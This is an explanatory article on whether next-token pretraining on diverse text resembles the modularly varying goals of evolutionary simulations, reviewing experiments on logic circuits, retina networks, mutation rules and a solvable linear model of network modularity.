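# Whether next-token pretraining on diverse text acts as a modularly varying environment

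## What are modularly varying goals, and what is next-token pretraining?

Modularly varying goals (MVG) is a method of simulated evolution in which the experimenter repeatedly changes the goal that the evolving networks must meet. Each goal combines the same subtasks in a different way. In experiments from 2005, networks that evolved this way developed a separate part for each subtask, whereas networks that evolved toward a single fixed goal had tangled connections.

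Next-token pretraining is the longest stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A program repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its predictions of the next token, or small piece of text, in web pages, books, computer code and much else. Predicting text well takes many skills, and some of them seem to recur across different kinds of text. For example, matching a verb to its subject helps with both a recipe and a court judgment. Perhaps mixed text affects a language model the way changing goals affected the evolving networks. If so, any division of labour inside trained models might have the same cause. This interests researchers who study the insides of these models, because a network with separable parts ought to be easier to understand and to alter safely.

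### Fitness, loss and modules

Simulated evolution and neural network training both search for good settings of a network, and both use a number to measure how good the settings are. In simulated evolution the number is fitness, and higher is better. The usual program, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of candidate networks, scores each one, makes more copies of the better ones and changes the copies at random. In neural network training the number is a loss, and lower is better. The program typically works on one network and calculates which small change to each weight (the numerical strength of a connection) would reduce the loss. A goal is fixed if the fitness function or loss function stays the same throughout the search.

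A module is a part of a network that does one identifiable job and whose units interact much more with one another than with the rest of the network. A part can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Structural modularity is separation visible in the connections or weights, while functional modularity is separation visible in the effects of removing a part, which harms some tasks but not others. Biologists have never settled on one meaning either. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) notes that a systems biologist may look for densely connected groups of nodes, a geneticist for genes that switch on together, and an evolutionary biologist for sequences that evolution has conserved. The 2005 experiments measured modularity in the network's wiring.

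### The circuits of 2005

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon wanted to explain why living things are modular when simulated evolution almost never produced modular designs. Organisms have organs, and proteins have domains that keep working when biologists move them to another protein. But modular designs are rare among the designs that work, and they are seldom the best ones. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because there are many ways to add a connection between two modules and almost always one of them raises fitness.

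In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1; with enough of them one can build any logic function. The circuits had four inputs and this goal:

$$G_1 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the correct output is 1 when X differs from Y and Z differs from W. To a person, the goal obviously splits into two XORs and an AND, and the experiment tested whether evolution would find that decomposition.

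To put a number on the answer, Kashtan and Alon used a score from network science, Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan had devised. One divides the nodes of a network into K groups and computes

$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{K}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, $l_s$ is the number with both ends inside group s, and $d_s$ is the number of connection ends that belong to nodes in group s. The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if connections were placed at random while each node kept the same number of them. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total. Three are inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen connection ends. If each triangle is a group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or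 about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. If all six nodes are in one group, Q is 0. A network's score is the highest Q among all the ways of dividing it into groups.

Raw Q has a defect: even a random network has some division that looks good by luck, and how good depends on its size and density. Kashtan and Alon corrected for this with a normalised score:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q_{\text{real}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

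$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average Q of randomised versions of the network, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest Q possible for a network with the same number of connections at each node. A $Q_m$ of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and 1 means it is as modular as possible.

With the goal fixed at $G_1$, evolution found circuits that computed the function perfectly and had a $Q_m$ of about 0.12. A typical circuit used ten gates and had no identifiable part that computed the XOR of X and Y.

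Then Kashtan and Alon repeated the experiment with one difference. Every 20 generations they swapped $G_1$ for a second goal, and 20 generations later swapped it back:

$$G_2 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ OR } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

The two goals disagree on eight of the sixteen possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one gets only half the inputs right when the goal switches to the other. The populations evolved circuits with a $Q_m$ of about 0.54 and readapted to each switch within about five generations by rewiring two connections. A typical circuit had eleven gates in three modules: one computed X XOR Y, one computed Z XOR W, and the third combined the two results by AND or by OR, depending on the goal.

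Changing two connections is enough to switch between the goals. The smallest XOR takes four NAND gates, so two XORs leave three of the eleven gates for the combining module. Suppose the XORs output a and b. The first of the three gates takes a as both inputs, the second takes b as both inputs, and the third takes the outputs of the first two, which gives a OR b. Moving one input of the first gate from a to b, and one input of the second from b to a, gives a AND b instead. The XORs don't have to change, because both goals use the same two.

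Lorenz and colleagues open their review with a parable that Herbert Simon published in 1962. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts. One assembles each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. The other builds subassemblies of about ten parts, so when the phone rings he loses only the subassembly he is working on. Each phone call corresponds to a change of goal.

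### Neural networks, controls and speed

Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks that took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns of pixels counted as an object. The fixed goal was to report whether there was an object on the left and an object on the right ("L AND R"), and the alternate goal replaced "and" with "or". $Q_m$ was about 0.15 under the fixed goal and about 0.35 under alternating goals, where one module processed each side and a small final part combined their outputs. This gap is smaller than the one for the circuits, and the result is less secure, because a team that tried to reproduce it in 2022 could not. A genetic algorithm also produced these networks, which had fewer than twenty nodes, so even a solid result would not have shown what gradient-based training does to large networks.

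Kashtan and Alon also found that switching between unrelated random goals did not produce modules, so the goals had to share subtasks as well as change. When they took modular circuits and held the goal fixed, under a pressure towards small circuits, the modularity decayed. The goals in these simulations had to keep varying to maintain modularity, which matters a good deal for any system whose goal never changes.

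Populations under MVG also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations than those with a fixed goal, which is surprising because one would expect a changing goal to slow evolution down. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that the speedup grew with the difficulty of the goal, roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed when the goal was fixed. By that rule, a goal that takes ten times as long to reach gains a speedup about five times as large. The same paper reproduces the main findings in a linear model simple enough to solve analytically.

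Lorenz and colleagues classify all this work as "templated modularity". The label fits because the experimenters divided the goals into parts, and evolution reproduced that division in the circuits. Alon's group described related goals in terms that sound apt for language models. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) describes past and future environments as belonging to the same "language", and finds that organisms with a history of such goals carry information about them that prepares them for new goals of the same family.

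### How next-token pretraining works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, commonly many thousands. The training data consist of documents such as encyclopaedia entries, forum threads and files of computer code. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once, so a longer document has to go in as several pieces.

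Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms these lists, and an output head converts the result into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next (*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). At each position, the network can use only the tokens up to that point.

Training compares that spread with the token that actually follows. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the cross-entropy loss is

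$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If it gave that token a probability of 0.9, the position adds about 0.11 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 0.25 it adds about 1.39, at 0.01 about 4.6. Confident mistakes are expensive, and the only way to a low loss is to put high probability on what people in fact wrote. During training the network never continues from its own guesses. Whatever it predicted, the next position receives the true text, a practice that goes by the name of teacher forcing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

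The training data are far too large to process before every adjustment. The program instead draws a minibatch, a sample of sequences from many documents, averages the loss over it, and takes one gradient step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the minibatch B. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and the small number η sets the step size. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Then the program draws another minibatch and repeats. This is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" refers to the random draw. Developers mostly use refinements of it that follow the same principle.

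Standard pretraining uses a single loss for the whole network and doesn't assign separate tasks to its parts. Backpropagation carries the error at the output back through all the layers, and every weight is corrected using that error. *SOLO* (2026) describes an experimental alternative, local learning, in which the designer divides the network into blocks of layers and gives each block its own loss. If a group of units comes to specialise in arithmetic or French during standard pretraining, it does so because specialising helped to lower the shared loss.

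What varies is the text. Developers assemble a mixture from several sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and decide how much of each to include. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, remark that the choice of these proportions still rests heavily on rules of thumb. If source k has the weight $w_k$ and the average loss on its documents is $\mathcal{L}_k$, the quantity that training drives down is the mixture loss:

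$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

The same formula scores a prediction in a sonnet, a tax form and a Python script. Some developers change the proportions of different kinds of text during training, but the formula stays the same.

### Where the comparison comes from

AI safety researchers learned of the evolutionary work largely through a 2019 post, *Evolution of Modularity*, in which the independent researcher John Wentworth summarised it. He stated the claim broadly, writing that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment." He took his examples from Alon's textbook. Bacteria need to chase or flee different chemicals in different environments, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, has had to do much the same job in every environment, and most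 of its pieces have no known distinct function.

There was some quantitative evidence that MVG describes real evolution, although Wentworth said he had seen none. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) found that bacteria from more variable habitats tended to have more modular metabolic networks. But a correlation across species is weak support for a particular mechanism, because variable habitats differ from stable ones in many other ways.

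Wentworth later extended the idea to machine learning, and expected trained networks to have internal parts that mirror the structure of their environment. In 2022 Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who posts as Avery took up the problem at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, with Wentworth as mentor. They published the results as a sequence of posts, *Selection Theorems* (2022). This team failed to reproduce the retina networks. They also noticed that modern neural networks seemed, at least on some measures, to be somewhat modular already, although nobody had switched their goals. The evolutionary story did not obviously explain this, so the team listed possible reasons. The architecture might act like a connection cost, a penalty on the number, length or strength of connections. Networks with very many weights might be too hard to fine-tune if they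 were not modular. Or stochastic gradient descent might introduce an effective variation in the goal, something like accidental MVG. They posed this last possibility as a question and did not answer it. They were considering neural networks in general, and the experiments they proposed used image classifiers.

One could argue that each document a language model trains on is a small goal. Continuing a legal contract, a chess commentary or a physics solution are different tasks, but they all share subtasks such as making verbs agree with their subjects, tracking what a pronoun refers to, copying a name from earlier in the text, and doing simple arithmetic. Each document requires a different selection of these subtasks, and each minibatch brings a new mix, so over a whole training run the network meets more combinations than any experimenter could write down. On this view, pretraining on web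 text varies goals as Kashtan and Alon did with their two, but on a much larger scale, and the network should end up with a module for each common subtask and some light machinery for recombining them.

That remains a conjecture about causes, and *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) treats the question of why modularity forms in language models as open. Biology also has a rival explanation to MVG that requires no change of goal. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules arise because a single genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, and separate parts keep those patterns from interfering with one another. At first sight, a language model seems more like that genotype than like a population of circuits readapting every 20 generations, because it uses one set of weights for every kind of document. The main doubt about comparing pretraining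 to MVG is that the pretraining loss never switches.

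## What does the selection argument require?

Whether a loss that never switches rules out the comparison depends on what the switching did for the evolving networks. Shared subtasks were not enough on their own, since the fixed goal of 2005 already contained two XORs and still gave tangled circuits. Nor was change, since unrelated goals produced no modules. The argument from varying goals to modular networks seems to need five things:

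1. Subtasks recur, so that several goals need the same computations.
2. The goals combine those subtasks in different ways.
3. The variation affects the optimiser, so that a network gains by being easy to change.
4. There are too many combinations for a network to become tuned to particular switches between them.
5. Something favours the modular solution over other solutions that perform equally well.

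This list is an interpretation of several experiments and their authors' explanations. No single source sets it out, and the evidence is much stronger for some items than for others.

The selection argument is best supported when the same subtasks recur in changing combinations. In the linear model that Kashtan's group solved analytically, goals that changed at random generally led to what Lorenz and colleagues call "evolutionary confusion". A separate comparison found that related goals sped up evolution, but random goals didn't do so reliably. Kashtan's group suggested that switching to a related goal speeds up evolution by moving a population away from a local maximum, a design that no small change improves. This explanation doesn't involve modules, so fast evolution under varying goals is not in itself a sign of modularity.

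### When is a change of goal modular?

The papers on varying goals mostly left readers to recognise a modular change when they saw one. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Introduction*, tried to define it. Suppose that training switches from a loss $L_1$ to a loss $L_2$. The change is modular if some network $N_1$ does well on $L_1$, some network $N_2$ does well on $L_2$, and the two have the same weights everywhere except inside one submodule. If $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ are the weights of the two networks and S is the set of weights in the submodule, then

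$$\theta^{(1)}_i=\theta^{(2)}_i\quad\text{for every } i\notin S$$

"Doing well" here means reaching the lowest possible loss in a network with far more weights than the task needs. If several submodules have to change, the definition treats them as one larger submodule. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, although the paper that introduced it says it should eventually become a scale, because part of a network can be more or less separate from the rest. The switch between the two logic goals easily meets the definition, because only connections inside the module that combines the XORs change.

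Unfortunately, almost every other change of task also counts as modular. A commenter on *Introduction* pointed out that a task often needs only a fraction of the available weights, say a tenth. One can then build a network for $L_1$ inside that tenth, replace it with a network for $L_2$ inside the same tenth, and leave the other weights unchanged. The two networks differ only inside one submodule, so the change counts as modular even if the tasks have nothing in common.

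The commenter considered two ways to fix the definition. The first is to call a change more modular the fewer weights it involves, but that would mostly measure how small a network the easier task needs. The second is to discard irrelevant weights before applying the definition, but then everything depends on what counts as irrelevant. Bushnaq accepted the objection and thought the second more promising, though he wanted to think about it further.

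The objection matters a good deal for language models because they have so many weights that nearly any two narrow tasks would fit into a small part of the network. The definition as it stands therefore can't show that web text varies modularly. A stricter version would require that removing the unchanged weights ruin the network's performance on each goal. The two XOR modules meet that condition, but a block of idle weights doesn't. Even then, the definition would only establish that a suitable pair of networks exists, and an optimiser might never find them.

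### Why a network should gain from being easy to change

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq argued from the number of weights that must change when a network that is perfect for $L_1$ is trained on $L_2$ instead. In a tangled network, changing one behaviour usually disturbs everything else, so perhaps almost all the weights need new values. If the network is modular in the right way, only one submodule needs to change. If that submodule holds a tenth of the weights, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

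Every practical optimiser slows down as the number of dimensions grows, so the modular network, which has fewer dimensions to search, should adapt sooner, though how much sooner is hard to calculate. Close to a minimum, the speed of gradient descent depends on the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. The team guessed that for D weights this ratio grows somewhere between $\sqrt{D}$ and D, and asked readers for advice. If that guess is right, searching a tenth of the dimensions would be about three to ten times as fast. The difference might be larger far from a minimum, where the optimiser can get stuck.

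But faster adaptation doesn't produce modular networks unless it affects which networks survive. In a genetic algorithm it does, because the networks that recover first after a switch leave the most copies. Even there the effect may be weak, because Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, note that being easy to change helps only over the long term, and that selection for it can't begin until a network is already modular enough to adapt faster. Gradient descent usually trains a single network, so there is no selection between faster and slower networks. For a varying goal to make that network modular, the repeated adjustments would have to move its weights towards a modular arrangement, and the parameter argument doesn't explain why they would.

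The argument also has an acknowledged gap. A tangled network might happen to need even fewer changes than the modular one for a particular switch, and counting weights does not rule this out.

### The failed replication

The team noticed the gap after trying to reproduce the 2005 retina experiment, which they chose over the logic circuits because it was simpler to program. Their networks were equally non-modular whether the goal was fixed or alternated between "and" and "or". Changing the mutation rate, population size and parent-selection method made no difference. They had not copied the original selection method exactly, and planned a closer replication. Still, they argued that such details shouldn't matter if varying goals are as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggests.

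Clune and colleagues used almost the same retina task with a different selection pressure. They kept the goal fixed at "left and right" and compared two treatments. In one, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost, which by default was the sum of the squared lengths of all their connections. Cost was the less important objective and affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs, in which a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations.

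The median network had a Q of 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. These are raw Q scores and can't be compared directly with the normalised scores of Kashtan and Alon. The inputs from the left and right halves of the retina fell into different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The cost didn't hurt performance, since the median network got every pattern right with it and about 98 per cent right without it.

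Clune and colleagues then took 50 perfect networks from each treatment and changed their goal once, from "and" to "or". The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. For the change from "or" to "and", the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. The modular networks adapted much faster, as the parameter argument predicts, but they had become modular before any goal changed.

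This gave McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq a possible explanation for their own failure. If a goal switches only once, selection has had no chance to adapt the networks to that switch, and a modular network does well because it can adjust to many possible changes. If the same switch happens hundreds of times, selection can find a non-modular network that is exceptionally good at that one switch. Repeating the switch would then select against modularity, or at least not for it. They also acknowledged that their program might simply have been unable to find modular solutions under any goals.

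The control runs of Clune and colleagues make the duller explanation more likely, or at least count against the other one. In some of those runs, the goals alternated without a connection cost. When they alternated quickly enough, the networks became about as modular as the fixed-goal networks with the cost. Slow alternation had a weaker effect, and combining alternation with the cost gave the highest modularity. Clune and colleagues used essentially the same mutations as the 2005 work. So two groups found that repeating a single pair of goals can produce modules, and a third group, with a somewhat different program, didn't. Networks can in principle become tuned to a particular switch, but evidently they don't always. If the result does depend on such details of the program, we should be less confident about extending it to gradient descent, which differs from all three programs far more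 than they differ from one another.

### Goals that never repeat

To prevent tuning, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq proposed randomly sampled modularly varying goals. The optimiser would draw from a large set of goals made of the same subtasks, so that a network would never be trained on the same goal twice, or too rarely to become tuned to it. They thought this might leave modular designs as the only good ones, but also that the optimiser might fail to converge. The proposal is the closest thing in this literature to the conjecture about web text.

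It seems to have had only an informal test. None of the five posts in the sequence by McDougall and the others has a title that mentions a result on random goals, and in one the team invites readers to run experiments for them. One reader accepted and trained networks on images of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. In some runs the network had to output x + y throughout. In others it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. The network had to infer a and b from its errors. For the last ten of the hundred passes, a and b were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same task.

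The reader then replaced one digit, kept the other, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to the overall size of that activity. If separate parts handled the two digits, many units would stay the same, giving a low score. The average was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and about 0.55 with the varying one, from around four runs each. That is a real difference in the expected direction. With 256 possible pairs of a and b, the goals would seldom have repeated. But training with varying goals sometimes failed completely, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure. A network with a lot of constant activity would also score low, even without modules. No fuller test of the proposal appears to have followed.

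### Many equally good solutions

Even where modular networks adapt faster, an optimiser has to find one first. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost, and found perfect networks at almost every combination, including many with high connection costs and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore did not favour modular networks. Among the perfect networks with low connection costs, those with the lowest costs were the most modular, so adding selection for low connection cost favoured modularity.

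A high modularity score is weak evidence that a network has found the subtasks. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that requires all eight pixels together, reporting whether any four of them are on, and the connection cost still raised modularity, though by less. In *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019), retina networks evolved under direct selection for a high modularity score (Q). Only 22 per cent of them divided the problem into left and right, compared with 92 per cent when the experimenters rewarded that division. Networks selected only for performance were again tangled.

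A very small network shows why a task with separate parts doesn't force a network to have them. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and each layer only multiplies by a matrix, so the output is $W_2W_1x$. The goal is for each output to copy its own input:

$$W_2W_1=I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The obvious solution sets both matrices to I, which gives each input its own hidden unit. But this also works:

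$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here each hidden unit mixes both inputs, and the second layer separates them again. Removing either hidden unit damages both outputs, so the network is not modular in structure or in function, even though its two outputs are independent. Any invertible $W_1$ will work, provided that $W_2$ is its inverse. With n inputs, an invertible matrix has n² numbers to choose, while a diagonal matrix, which keeps the inputs apart, has only n. For a hundred inputs, that means 10,000 numbers for an invertible matrix and 100 for a diagonal one. A randomly chosen solution therefore has zero probability of being modular, even if solutions that merely reorder the hidden units also count as modular.

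To illustrate the parameter argument, suppose the goal now changes so that the second output must be twice the second input. The modular network needs only one weight doubled. The tangled network needs more than one change, such as doubling both weights in the second row of $W_2$ or both in the second column of $W_1$. A search that changes one weight at a time will therefore tend to adapt the modular network sooner.

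### Mutations that add and mutations that multiply

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, evolved networks of this kind, with populations of 500 pairs of matrices. Fitness depended on how close the product of the two matrices came to a goal matrix that never changed, with no penalty for connections. The experiment varied only the form of the mutations. Additive mutations added a random number to a weight, and multiplicative mutations multiplied the weight by a random number, usually close to 1.

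Evolution reached high fitness with both kinds of mutation. When the goal was the identity matrix, additive mutations produced tangled pairs of matrices, as one would expect if evolution arrived at a solution more or less at random. Multiplicative mutations produced two matrices that were diagonal, up to the order of the hidden units, and each diagonal weight in one was the inverse of the corresponding weight in the other. When the goals were made of larger separate blocks, multiplicative mutations produced matrices with the same blocks.

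A problem with two weights, x and y, that must add up to 1 shows why. Every point on the line x + y = 1 is a perfect solution. Under additive mutations the population spread out along this line, but under multiplicative mutations it gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1). A multiplicative mutation that changes a weight by a quarter moves a weight of 2 by 0.5, but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.0025. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and a weight of exactly zero can never change. The population drifts among the perfect solutions until it settles near one with as many zeros as possible. If the goal consists of separate parts, that solution is modular.

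Multiplying by a number centred on 1 also tends to shrink weights, because a halved weight must double to regain its original value, and doublings are rarer than halvings. Friedlander and colleagues found that modules also evolved when increases and decreases were equally likely, so this imbalance wasn't essential. Consistent with this, Clune and colleagues got no modules when they made mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. A tendency to lose connections doesn't seem to be enough if lost connections can easily come back.

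Selection couldn't be too strict, or the population would get stuck on a non-modular solution. Additive mutations could also produce many zeros if the experimenters forbade negative weights. Neither qualification changes the main implication for language models, which is that even a fixed goal can produce modules if its parts are separable and the search tends to keep small weights small.

### What does a gradient step resemble?

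One can compare gradient descent with these mutations by working out a step for the same two-layer network. Take the loss to be half the squared distance between $W_2W_1$ and the goal G, and write E for the error $W_2W_1-G$. A gradient step is then

$$W_1\leftarrow W_1-\eta\,W_2^{\top}E,\qquad W_2\leftarrow W_2-\eta\,E\,W_1^{\top}$$

A gradient step adds an amount to each weight that doesn't depend on the weight's own size, so a weight of zero will usually change. In this respect the step resembles an additive mutation, except that it follows the slope of the loss and changes all the weights together.

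The resemblance isn't complete, because each layer's step depends on the other layer's weights. If a path through one hidden unit has the same small weight w going in and coming out, its strength is $u=w^2$, and one step changes that strength by about $-2\eta ue$, where e is the error. Because the change is proportional to u, a weak path grows slowly at first, much as a small weight does under multiplicative mutation, and a hidden unit that does nothing can remain nearly idle for a long time.

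But modularity requires a unit that processes the left half of the retina to ignore the right half, not just some units to be idle. The gradient on a stray connection from the right half depends on the unit's outgoing weights, which are large because the unit is in use. Even if the stray connection is close to zero, its steps are as large as those of a useful connection with the same error signal, and nothing keeps it near zero. Additive mutation is therefore the better comparison for connections between would-be modules.

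In this linear network, suppose we replace $W_1$ by $RW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2R^{\top}$, where $R$ is any rotation. The rotation cancels in the product, so the network computes the same function. The gradients rotate in the same way, so the two networks still compute the same function after every later step. If the original network was diagonal, a rotation by 45 degrees makes every weight nonzero, so the rotated network is no longer modular. It still learns exactly as fast as the modular one, however often the goal switches. The modular network has fewer weights to change, but at least in this case that gives it no advantage, because gradient descent changes all the weights in a single step.

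Weight decay, a common addition to training, doesn't help here. It resembles a multiplicative mutation because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. But it shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, and it amounts to a penalty on the sum of their squares, which a rotation leaves unchanged. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values would distinguish the two networks. That sum is 2 for the two-by-two identity matrix and about 2.83 after a 45-degree rotation. Such a penalty is a form of connection cost. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning became modular as the experimenters penalized connections more heavily.

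Language models are not linear, which weakens the result considerably. Their hidden units apply a curved or kinked function to their inputs one unit at a time, so rotating a hidden layer generally changes what the network computes. Popular optimisers such as Adam also scale the step for each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry even in a linear network. Either feature could favour modular arrangements, but the algebra doesn't establish that it does. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) takes the view that stochastic gradient descent in large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular, though its own networks became modular after a penalty modelled on the noise in biological neurons was added. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq had the opposite impression of modern networks, but they doubted that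 the usual measures captured what they meant by modularity. If mixed text does make language models modular, something in the training or the architecture presumably has to favour modularity, as connection costs and multiplicative mutations did in the simulations.

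## Is one fixed loss on mixed data the same as goals that switch?

A fixed loss on mixed data can still contain many goals, because it adds together the losses on every kind of text. In a linear model that Kashtan's group solved exactly, adding goals together has the same effect as switching between them. The effects differ for the logic circuits of 2005, because their two goals require opposite outputs for half of the inputs. Language modelling has something in common with both cases.

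### A model simple enough to solve

Kashtan and colleagues looked for the simplest system that would show the main results of the simulations. What evolves in their model is a matrix A, which turns a list of N input numbers, v, into a list of N outputs, Av. In a bacterium, the inputs could be the amounts of various nutrients, and the outputs the activity of the genes that use them. A goal consists of k inputs, each with a desired output. If the columns of V are the inputs and the columns of U are the desired outputs, the fitness of A is

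$$F(A)=F_0-\lVert AV-U\rVert^2-\varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2$$

$F_0$ is the most an organism can gain from perfect outputs. The next term is the total squared error. The last term is a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of all the entries of A, multiplied by a small number ε. ε is small because correct outputs matter much more to an organism than saving material does.

The model uses hill climbing instead of a genetic algorithm. Each entry of A changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness in that direction, so the process is a continuous version of gradient descent, and the penalty has the same form as weight decay. This makes the model closer to neural network training than the 2005 experiments were, although Kashtan and colleagues found similar results with genetic algorithms.

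A matrix is modular in this model if all its nonzero entries lie in blocks along the diagonal. Each group of outputs then depends only on its own group of inputs. With two inputs and two outputs, a modular matrix is diagonal.

### Two goals, separately and together

The smallest example has two goals with one input each:

$$G_1:\ (1,1)\mapsto(1,1),\qquad G_2:\ (1,-1)\mapsto(1,-1)$$

The identity matrix satisfies both, but it isn't the fittest matrix for either. Let (a, b) be the first row of A. $G_1$ requires only that a + b = 1, and of all the pairs that add up to 1, the cheapest is a = b = ½. $G_2$ requires that a − b = 1, and there the cheapest pair is ½ and −½. The second row works out in the same way. Apart from corrections of order ε, the fittest matrices are

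$$A_1=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices are tangled, since each output depends on both inputs, and both have a penalty of ε, compared with 2ε for the identity. Under $G_1$ the two inputs are always equal, so copying one is no more accurate than averaging them. The penalty therefore determines which matrix is best, and a sum of squares is lowest when the weight is spread evenly. Weight decay would be counterproductive here because it favours the tangled matrix.

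When the goals alternate, the point (a, b) moves straight towards the line a + b = 1 under $G_1$ and straight towards the line a − b = 1 under $G_2$. The lines cross at (1, 0), where the stray connection b is zero. Because they cross at right angles, one visit to each line is enough to bring the point close to the crossing. The second row ends up near (0, 1) for the same reason, so the whole matrix ends up near the identity.

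If the goals alternate very quickly, A barely moves before the next switch, and over many switches it follows the average of the two slopes. The average of two slopes is the slope of the average, so A climbs the averaged fitness:

$$\bar F(A)=\tfrac12F_1(A)+\tfrac12F_2(A)$$

For the first row, the two error terms combine neatly:

$$\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2+\tfrac12(a-b-1)^2=(a-1)^2+b^2$$

Once we include the penalty, $\bar F$ is highest at a = 1/(1 + ε) and b = 0, so the stray connection disappears. The best matrix is the identity, slightly shrunk. If ε is 0.01, its diagonal entries are about 0.99.

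$\bar F$ is a fixed function, and its negative is a mixture loss with equal weights and some weight decay. In this model, then, a fixed loss on mixed data has the same effect as switching goals.

Modularity also decayed in this model under a single fixed goal, which Kashtan and colleagues took as a sign that goals must keep varying. But holding $G_1$ fixed also removes $G_2$, and the decay may come from that loss instead. The averaged fitness is fixed too, yet the identity remains the best matrix as long as both goals count towards the average.

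The two goals don't need equal weights. Kashtan and colleagues found that the modular matrix wins whatever share of the time each goal gets, unless one share is very small. How small follows from the averaged fitness. If $G_2$ has a share q, the best first row satisfies

$$a+b=\frac{2(1-q)}{2(1-q)+\varepsilon},\qquad a-b=\frac{2q}{2q+\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.01, the stray entry b is 0.02 when $G_2$ has a tenth of the weight, 0.16 when it has a hundredth, and almost 0.5 when it has none. A rare goal does little to untangle the matrix once its share of the weight is as small as ε. A rare kind of text in a training mixture could have a similarly weak effect.

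### Why the mixture converges faster

With $G_1$ alone, the matrix quickly reaches the line of correct solutions, then moves slowly along it towards the point with the smallest penalty. The error falls at the rate 2(2 + ε), but only the penalty drives movement along the line, at the rate 2ε. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\varepsilon t}$, so convergence takes a time of about 1/ε. Under the averaged fitness, the matrix converges at the rate 2(1 + ε) in every direction, which takes a time of about 1, however small ε is. If ε is 0.01, the slowest movement under the average is about a hundred times as fast as under $G_1$.

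The same thing happens in larger systems. A goal with k independent inputs leaves N − k directions in which each row of A moves slowly. Mixing several goals removes all the slow directions if together they contain N independent inputs. Kashtan and colleagues compare the fixed goal to a flat ridge and the combined goals to a steep peak.

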